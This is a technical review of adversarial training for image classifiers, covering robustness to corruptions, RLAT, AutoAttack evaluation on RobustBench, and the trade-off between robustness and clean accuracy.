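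Radii in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms are easy to confuse. Changing all 3,072 values by 1/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.22$, and changing them by 8/255, the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius, moves it 1.74. That distance is beyond the right-hand edge of the table, where adversarial training no longer beats standard training.

Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at large radii to the loss of clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies more clean images usually misclassifies more corrupted ones too. This explanation fits Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, which classified only 60.5% of clean images correctly.

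The radius doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because at the same radius of 8/255, Ford and colleagues saw a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.8. Ford and colleagues used a larger network and different training settings. Their average also leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes two of the validation corruptions. Network size probably plays some part, because a Wide ResNet also gained more than a ResNet-18 in Kireev and colleagues' tests (9.9 points against 8.8, each with $\ell_2$ training at its best radius).

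### Little gain on larger images

Choosing the radius carefully helped much less on ImageNet-100. The table gives the best result for each norm, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

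Kireev and colleagues present a 0.9-point gain in accuracy as evidence that adversarial training helps on ImageNet-C as well as CIFAR-10-C. This evidence is weak because the gain is small and apparently comes from one training run. AugMix raised accuracy by 11.8 points in the same experiments.

The small gain came from severe corruptions. At severity 5 the $\ell_2$ network was 2.5 points better than the standard one (27.9% against 25.4%), but at severity 1 it was 0.8 points worse, so it would not help someone who mostly expects mild corruptions.

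Adversarial training improved calibration on small images but not consistently on larger ones. On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with $\ell_\infty$ training and to 10.5% with $\ell_2$ training. On ImageNet-100-C, it fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with $\ell_2$ training but rose to 12.4% with $\ell_\infty$ training.

### Why a tiny radius helps against large corruptions

It's surprising that adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 helps at all, because the corrupted images lie far outside the region covered by training. At the middle severity, JPEG compression moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average distance of 2.1, and fog moves it by 7.2.

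For Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues have a convincing explanation. In a linear classifier, a plane separates the correctly classified versions of an image from the errors, which fill the half-space beyond it. Let the clean image lie at distance $d$ from the plane.

Noise moves the image a long way, but almost all of that movement runs parallel to the plane and has no effect on the answer. Only the movement towards the plane matters. It is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that this number exceeds $d$:

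$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, the nearest error is at a distance of

$$d = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{150528} \approx 39$. The nearest error is roughly 170 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy. A small error rate under heavy noise therefore occurs alongside tiny adversarial perturbations.

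The same formula shows why a small radius can have a large effect. If adversarial training moves the plane only 0.1 farther away, from 0.23 to 0.33, the error rate under the same noise falls from 1% to about 0.04%.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

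The formula estimates the scale of the distance to the nearest error well, but it can be far off for an individual image. The network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that category found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong category found an error at 0.024.

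### What the isoperimetric step proves

Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take noisy copies of an image with noise level $\sigma$, and let the classifier get a share $\mu$ of them wrong, with $\mu$ below one half. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error satisfies

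$$\epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, as they do for a linear classifier. No other arrangement of the same share of errors keeps them farther from a typical noisy image.

For half of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ to be at least 0.5 away from any error, the error rate under that noise must be no more than $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. A classifier therefore cannot resist small perturbations of noisy images unless it classifies almost all of the noisy images correctly.

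However, the inequality concerns distances from the noisy copies, whereas adversarial training usually starts from clean images. The inequality therefore does not prove that pushing errors away from clean images will lower the error rate under noise. On MNIST, adversarial training raised that error rate. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$, a standard network classified 96.9% of digits correctly and an adversarially trained one 78.2%. With random black pixels, the figures were 81.4% and 27.5%. A digit classifier can become robust to small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, and the adversarially trained network seems to have done this.

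The inequality also applies only to Gaussian noise. Blur, frost and JPEG compression change an image in directions that depend on the image itself, so there is no reason to expect that only a tiny part of the change is towards a misclassified image.

The corruption results match this limit fairly well. The following accuracies, in per cent, are Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C figures averaged by group. RLAT and AdvProp are variants of adversarial training described below.

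| Training | Clean | 3 noise corruptions | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 76.9 | 84.8 |

Adversarial training gained 28.7 points on noise and 3.7 on the other corruptions, where it did no better than training with plain Gaussian noise added to half the images. Its advantage is that it achieves the large gain on noise without training on noise, so its noise scores are a fair test of performance on unseen corruptions.

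The improvement on the other corruptions needs a separate explanation. Yin and colleagues' frequency account partly explains it, since a network that depends less on fine detail suffers less from blur and compression. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something like the half-space mechanism may also apply to other corruptions, but they have not shown this.

They explain why adversarial training avoids the overfitting to one noise level that harms noise training. Noise training lowers the average loss at one distance from the image, while adversarial training lowers the highest loss anywhere within a given radius, including at the clean image. In their measurements, the loss of an adversarially trained network had no dip at a particular noise level. Mixing in clean images greatly helped noise training but did not improve adversarial training.

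Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 78.3% for a simpler method that penalises the size of the loss gradient. The two methods are roughly equivalent for very small perturbation radii, but the gap shows that searching for a damaging perturbation adds robustness that the penalty does not.

### Perceptual distance and relaxed training

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms a classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, the most severe fog changes an image by a distance of 10.2 and the most severe brightness change by 13.0, yet fog causes many more errors. For elastic distortions, the distance falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity increases.

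Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the signals that two images produce inside a trained network:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \, \|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$. The weights $\alpha_l$ come from people's judgements of which images look more alike. LPIPS gives 0.33 for the most severe fog and 0.13 for the most severe brightness change, which puts the two in the right order. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS follows a standard network's error rate more closely than pixel distance does, except on noise.

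Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had already used LPIPS as the size limit in adversarial training. The projection step is difficult because no formula gives the nearest image within an LPIPS limit, so their methods either approximate it with many extra passes through the network or replace the limit with a penalty. Even the fast version, Fast PAT, uses ten-step attacks.

Calian and colleagues report an error of 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C for perceptual adversarial training (PAT), compared with 10.9% for AugMix. Kireev and colleagues did somewhat better using Fast PAT with a smaller radius tuned for corruptions, with errors of 19.4% in one table and 17.6% in another (accuracies of 80.6% and 82.4%). The two studies used different networks, so the smaller radius may not explain all of the improvement.

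Kireev and colleagues avoid the projection problem with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). The idea is easiest to follow with a single layer.

1. **Split the network in two.** The first part turns image $x$ into signals $\phi(x)$, and the second part $h$ turns these into a prediction, $h(\phi(x))$.
2. **Write down the perceptual attack.** It looks for the pixel change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while the signals change by no more than $\epsilon$:

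$$\max_\delta \; J\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

3. **Give the change in the signals a name**, $u = \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$. The loss then depends only on $\phi(x) + u$.
4. **Drop the requirement that a real image produces $u$.** The program may now choose any $u$ within the limit:

$$\max_{\|u\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; J\big(h(\phi(x) + u),\, y\big)$$

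5. **Do the same at several layers.** RLAT perturbs the input, the first layer of filters and the output of each of the network's four main stages. The limit for layer $l$ is $\epsilon_l = \frac{1}{l}\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\epsilon$, where $d_l$ is the number of values in that layer and $d_{\text{in}}$ the number in the image.
6. **Take one step.** A single backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_l$ at every chosen layer, and the perturbation is $u_l = \epsilon_l \nabla_l / \|\nabla_l\|_2$. The program adds all the perturbations at once and updates the parameters on the resulting loss.

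Step 4 makes the limit an ordinary $\ell_2$ radius. The method can then scale the gradient to the right length instead of computing the difficult projection, so it takes little compute. However, the network may train on internal signals that no image could produce.

RLAT keeps little of the original perceptual measure. It calculates distances in the classifier it is training rather than in a fixed network, so the weights based on human judgements no longer apply. Kireev and colleagues chose the formula for the limits because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. RLAT is better described as adversarial training at several layers than as training based on human perception.

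### Results alone and with AugMix

RLAT alone is slightly more accurate than $\ell_2$ adversarial training, with 84.1% against 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% against 48.4% on ImageNet-100-C. Over three seeds, its CIFAR-10-C accuracy averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the difference on that benchmark is probably real. But most of that difference comes from the noise corruptions, and RLAT's advantage on the other twelve corruptions is only about 0.2 points.

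RLAT is more useful as an addition to augmentation. The table gives corruption accuracy in per cent, before and after adding it.

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 → 84.1 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 → 87.8 | – |
| Stylized ImageNet | – | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3x3 | – | 57.7 → 58.3 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.6 → 88.5 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
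| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6 → 89.6 | 59.3 → 61.1 |

Accuracy rose in every combination, but the gains were small where the other method was already strong. Adding the consistency loss to plain AugMix images helped at least as much as adding RLAT did (2.0 points against 1.9 on CIFAR-10-C, and 7.0 against 2.5 on ImageNet-100-C). The consistency loss is therefore a better first addition to AugMix than adversarial training.

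Adding plain adversarial training to AugMix gives part of the benefit of adding RLAT. On CIFAR-10-C, full AugMix reached 88.6% accuracy alone, 89.0% with either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ adversarial training, and 89.6% with RLAT. The difference between the norms disappears when adversarial training is combined with AugMix.

On CIFAR-10, adding RLAT to full AugMix lowered clean accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.8%. On ImageNet-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, from 88.4% to 87.1%, and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 points. If a share $f$ of the images in use are corrupted about as badly as the benchmark's, adding RLAT changes overall accuracy by $1.8f - 1.3(1-f)$ points, which is positive only when $f$ is above 42%. Few cameras produce that many badly corrupted images, so AugMix alone is usually the better choice for photographs of this size.

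RLAT also reduced calibration error in every combination. With full AugMix, it fell from 6.5% to 5.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 1.9% to 1.8% on ImageNet-100-C. With Adversarial Noise Training, it fell from 5.1% to 4.4% on ImageNet-100-C.

### Training time

Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on one V100 graphics processor. The table gives the time in hours.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
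|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ adversarial, one step | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| RLAT | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Fast PAT | 9.4 | 120 |

Fast PAT's developers reported the 120 hours after training a larger network, ResNet-50, on four other processors, so only the CIFAR-10 times are directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, RLAT was about five times as fast as Fast PAT.

One-step adversarial training took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as standard training. Searching for a good radius adds more time than that. Kireev and colleagues tried eight $\ell_2$ radii on CIFAR-10, which takes about 10 hours in total, compared with 0.8 hours for one standard network.

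### AdvProp and separate normalisation

AdvProp, by Xie and colleagues, trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Like AugMax's DuBIN, it keeps separate normalisation averages for the two kinds of image. At test time it uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

AdvProp's separate layers hardly affect average corruption accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp scored 82.9% and ordinary $\ell_\infty$ training on adversarial images alone scored 82.7%. AdvProp needs up to 50% more training time for the same number of adversarial images. Kireev and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is enough.

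AdvProp, however, had higher clean accuracy than ordinary $\ell_\infty$ training (94.7% compared with 93.3%). It also had the highest average accuracy in the grouped table on the twelve corruptions other than noise, largely because it lost almost no accuracy on fog. It did worse on noise, which lowered its overall average. AdvProp is therefore worth trying where bad weather affects the images more often than sensor noise does. The comparison covers only one small network on small images, and it does not separate the effect of AdvProp's normalisation layers from that of the clean images in its training.

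### Full ImageNet and transformers

Kireev and colleagues did not search for the best radius on the full ImageNet because it would have required too much computation. Their results therefore don't show whether Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 would have gained from a smaller radius. The small gain on ImageNet-100 suggests that it would have improved slightly at best, instead of losing 10 points. Searching over noise distributions has worked far better on the full data set, where Adversarial Noise Training gained about 11 points.

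Recent papers add little on this question. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* studies fine-tuning with blur and noise, which is not adversarial training in the usual sense. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) is a theoretical study of attacks, not corruptions. In its simplified model, no classifier can do better than chance under attack once the attack radius exceeds the strength of the signal that distinguishes the categories. This agrees with the general advice to keep the radius small, but it doesn't give a specific radius for real photographs.

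*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests corruptions on CIFAR-10-C. Its new method beat plain adversarial training, the runner-up, by 0.57 points. The comparison includes only adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether they beat a network trained normally or with AugMix.

### Choosing the norm and radius

The following procedure keeps the cost of the search down.

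1. **Train the baselines.** Train a standard network and one with full AugMix on the same schedule. If AugMix is already good enough, stop there.
2. **Start with $\ell_2$.** It beat $\ell_\infty$ on both data sets and with both network sizes that Kireev and colleagues tried, though by less than a point each time.
3. **Try a short list of radii.** For images of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 are sensible first values. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, start with 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the values that Kireev and colleagues searched. If the best value is at either end of the list, extend the list in that direction. For $\ell_\infty$ on small images, start at 1/255.
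4. **Use the one-step attack, then check it.** Run PGD with ten or more steps against the trained network at the same radius. If accuracy collapses, catastrophic overfitting has occurred, and training needs several steps or a smaller radius.
5. **Choose by the four validation corruptions**, and set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy beforehand. Kireev and colleagues checked this way of choosing against choosing on the test corruptions. It picked the same radius in five of six cases, and in the sixth the test accuracy was the same.
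6. **Adjust for the expected corruption.** If sensor noise is the main problem, try radii two to five times larger. If frost or changes in brightness matter more, try smaller ones.
7. **Search again after adding augmentation.** The best radius for a network trained alone may be too large with AugMix or DeepAugment. With DeepAugment, Kireev and colleagues searched RLAT radii from 0.005 to 0.05, compared with 0.05 to 0.25 for RLAT alone.
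8. **Repeat the final comparison with several seeds.** Many of the differences between these methods are below one point, and a single run can't establish a difference that small.

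## Adversarial perturbations and the cost in clean accuracy

The radii that work best against corruptions are several times smaller than those researchers use to test defences against attackers. A classifier that must withstand an attacker therefore needs adversarial training at a larger radius, which usually lowers its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that loss has become fairly small. The best network in a public ranking in April 2026 classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, and 73.7% under a strong attack. Classifiers trained with AugMix keep their clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack is less than 1%.

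### Measuring adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack tries to change each label. Images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also count as errors, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The figure means little unless it comes with the norm, the radius and the attack used. For CIFAR-10 the usual setting is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. For ImageNet a common choice is 4/255.

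An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack searches poorly, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. *AugRmixAT* (2022), which proposes a combined training method, also tests an ordinary Wide ResNet with no defence on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. The network kept 56.3% accuracy under the one-step attack, 5.1% under PGD with ten steps and 0.8% with twenty. The one-step attack alone would have made this network look fairly robust.

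PGD can also fail, for reasons that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to its fixed step size and its loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replace that loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

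$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{best wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{highest}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Each $s$ is a score, or logit, which the network turns into a probability. The numerator compares the best-scoring wrong category with the correct one, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct category scores 10 and the other two score 8 and 2. The correct category has a probability of 0.88, and the DLR is $-2/8 = -0.25$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the predicted category nor the DLR, but the probability rounds to 1 and the usual gradient disappears.

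Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each defence:

- PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size, which starts at twice the radius and halves when progress slows
- the same search with a version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong categories in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so vanishing gradients can't stop it

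AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks and found a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 networks the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training described below.

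| Defence | Clean | Adversarial, as first reported | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3 | 68.7 | 36.5 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 58.6 | 29.4 |

The first two defences lost about three percentage points each, while the other two lost about half their reported accuracy or more. In the most extreme case, a network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.0% under the same attack with the DLR loss.

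### RobustBench and the best current results

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. An adaptive attack, which an expert designs for one particular defence, can be more thorough, but RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* notes that such attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. The leaderboard therefore accepts only networks that meet certain restrictions, so that a fixed set of attacks gives a reliable estimate of their robustness.

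Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest adversarial accuracy demonstrated. MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in a trained network's internal signals, scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A modified attack that could work around the filter lowered this to 73.1%, which moved MeanSparse from first place to second. On the CIFAR-100 ranking, the same kind of attack lowered its accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%, and it lost first place there too.

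The leading CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy at a radius of 8/255. A standard Wide ResNet has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best network has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% adversarial accuracy.

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet and found 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% adversarial accuracy at 4/255. Its developers had reported 33.4% adversarial accuracy. Because this result is old, RobustBench's separate ImageNet ranking is a better basis for judging a new defence.

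### What augmentation does under attack

Augmentation makes a network slightly harder to attack at very small radii. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with PGD and a second gradient-based attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. (The clean figures for the first three networks are 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than those in the paper's other tables.)

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ attack, radius 0.12 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.001 |
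|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 1x1 | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, noise training raised accuracy by about 10 points and adversarial training raised it by 40. Searching for the most damaging kind of noise to train on was hardly better than using plain Gaussian noise, although it had made the network far more tolerant of random noise. The attack's radius of 0.001 is very small, about a quarter of one brightness level and a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. At larger radii, the noise-trained networks would do worse.

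AugMix provides no protection at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. *AugRmixAT* reports that a Wide ResNet trained with AugMix had a clean accuracy of 96.5% but only 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 0.8% for standard training, 3.0% for Mixup and 1.6% for CutMix. AugMix trains the model to make consistent predictions across randomly altered images, but an attacker searches for changes that a random sample is unlikely to contain.

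### Why an attacker can force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. There are two categories, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one reliable feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

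With $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.03$ and 10,000 weak features, a single weak feature has the correct sign 51.2% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10000} = 0.01$, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which points to the wrong category. The reliable feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

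| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Reliable feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 |

A cleverer combination of features can't escape the problem. On clean inputs, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other category. They now contradict the reliable feature 95% of the time, and the classifier still sides with them in at least four fifths of the conflicts. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has an adversarial accuracy of at most

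$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

More training data would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier learned.

The same example helps explain why augmentation doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. Suppose the training program adds a random amount between −0.06 and 0.06 to every weak feature. The changes mostly cancel, so the average typically moves by only about 0.0003. The weak features remain useful and the classifier can keep using them, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker who moves them all in the same harmful direction.

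Augmentation can raise clean accuracy, as AugMix did for ResNet-50, because the altered copies work like additional examples and make the network less likely to memorise accidental details of the training photographs. Large-radius adversarial training, by contrast, discourages the network from using details that also help on new photographs.

A small radius reduces clean accuracy much less. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features still has a mean of $0.02y$ and predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time. The reliable feature is less accurate than that, so even a classifier trained against this attack should keep using the weak ones. This fits the modest loss of clean accuracy at the small radii that help with corruptions.

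### Controlling the balance with TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the balance into a setting. Their method, TRADES, uses the loss

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x + \delta)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's prediction from its clean-image prediction, whether or not the clean-image prediction is correct. It resembles AugMix's consistency loss, but uses the most damaging change within the radius instead of random alterations. Papers often write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

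With $\beta = 0$, TRADES is standard training. A larger $\beta$ makes predictions more stable around each image but leaves the network less freedom to fit the labels. In *AugRmixAT*'s CIFAR-10 tests, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 87.4% to 85.4%. Adversarial accuracy rose by 1.3 points under twenty-step PGD and by 2.4 points under a version of PGD with a different loss. These changes are small compared with the 8.7 points of clean accuracy that TRADES loses relative to standard training even at $\beta = 1$.

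### How much of the loss is avoidable

Tsipras and colleagues use an example to prove that a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can be unavoidable, but they do not prove that it is unavoidable for photographs. People easily recognise slightly perturbed photographs, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to small perturbations.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, based on limited data. It constructs a problem in which the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training on few examples still lowers clean accuracy. Requiring the right answer throughout a region around each training example makes the function harder to learn, so a model trained on few examples can meet that requirement near the training points and do worse between them. The conflict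 between robustness and clean accuracy disappears with enough examples.

If this explanation is right, more data should raise clean and adversarial accuracy together. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training, in which a standard network labels additional images and a second network is then trained adversarially on them. They found that this removed most of the trade-off.

The CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench also fit the prediction. All the networks in the table are Wide ResNets of the same size (WRN-70-16), and the figures are in per cent.

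| Additional training images | Year | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 50 million from better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The first two networks are the fairest comparison because they come from the same paper. Adding real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and adversarial accuracy by 8.7 points. For generated images, quality seems to matter as well as quantity. Going from 1 million to 100 million hardly changed clean accuracy, while half as many images from better generators raised both clean and adversarial accuracy by more than 4 points. The training methods also changed between those papers, so the images may not account for all of the improvement.

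A second pair of networks on RobustBench, from a 2024 paper on a modified KL divergence, gives similar evidence. Adding 20 million generated images to the training data raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 92.2% and adversarial accuracy from 57.1% to 67.7%, even though the network trained with them was slightly smaller.

RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so a defence trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images can appear in the same category as one that uses 300 million generated images. Anyone comparing two defences should check the notes for each entry.

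Larger networks also improve adversarial accuracy, but there may be a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the leading network, measured how adversarial accuracy grows with network size, data and image quality. With 300 million generated images, the smaller of its two ranked networks reached 71.6% under attack and the larger one 73.7%. The fitted trend levels off near 90%. The researchers estimated that people would also score about 90% on such images, because some perturbations at 8/255 make an image look like something else, and no classifier can be expected to recover the original label in those cases.

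Limited data thus explains much of the loss on CIFAR-10, though probably not all of it. An ordinary Wide ResNet trained with Mixup reached 97.1% on clean images in the *AugRmixAT* tests, so the leading network loses at least 3 points of clean accuracy. It is only 1.1 points below RobustBench's standard network, but that gap understates the loss because the standard network is much smaller and had no generated images. These results don't show how much of the loss more data would recover for larger photographs, where good training images are harder to generate in such numbers.

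### Which checkpoint to keep

During adversarial training, a network's accuracy on new images under attack can peak and then fall, which researchers call robust overfitting. When this happens, the final version of the network is not the best one, so it's worth saving copies during training, testing each under attack on held-out images, and keeping the one with the best balance of clean and adversarial accuracy.

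*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) reports a related pattern for corruptions, in which a network's first layers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images early in training and less consistently later. Freezing these layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state partway through training, then updating them very slowly, raised it to 43.1%.

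The deeper layers trained to the end in every experiment, so the results do not support keeping an early checkpoint of the whole network. The methods can also reduce clean accuracy. With AugMix, freezing lowered the mCE from 71.7 to 70.8 and left clean accuracy about the same, while returning to an earlier state lowered the mCE to 68.9 but reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%. The study measured robustness to corruptions, not to attacks.

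### Defending against attacks and corruptions together

Adversarial training at the usual attack radius does little for corruptions, and AugMix does nothing against attacks, so several researchers have combined them. Martinez-Martinez and Brown (2022), in *RobustAugMix*, replace one of AugMix's two altered copies with an adversarial example:

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x);\; p_\theta(x_{\text{augmix}});\; p_\theta(x + \delta^*)\big)$$

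Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that PGD finds. The classification loss still applies only to the clean image, and the adversarial example affects training only through the consistency term. According to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, this protects clean accuracy but reduces adversarial accuracy somewhat.

The medical study therefore proposes a variant, RTDA, that changes the first term to $J(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$, which trains the network to classify the adversarial image correctly. On ultrasound images, RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy at the largest attack radius tested, while RobustAugMix fell to around 30%. But RTDA also lost some clean accuracy on these images. On X-rays, plain adversarial training still beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points at large radii.

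Those tests used twenty-step PGD, which may overstate adversarial accuracy. The only natural change they included was a shift in contrast, which the training augmentation also used, so they provide little evidence about robustness to unseen corruptions.

*AugRmixAT* goes further and combines AugMix, adversarial examples and several ways of blending different images. For each batch, the program makes an AugMix copy and a ten-step adversarial copy of every image. It then applies the same kind of blending, such as Mixup or CutMix, to the originals and both sets of copies. The loss has three parts:

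$$\mathcal{L} = J(\theta, x', y') + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x');\, p_\theta(\bar{x}')\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x');\, p_\theta(\hat{x}')\big)$$

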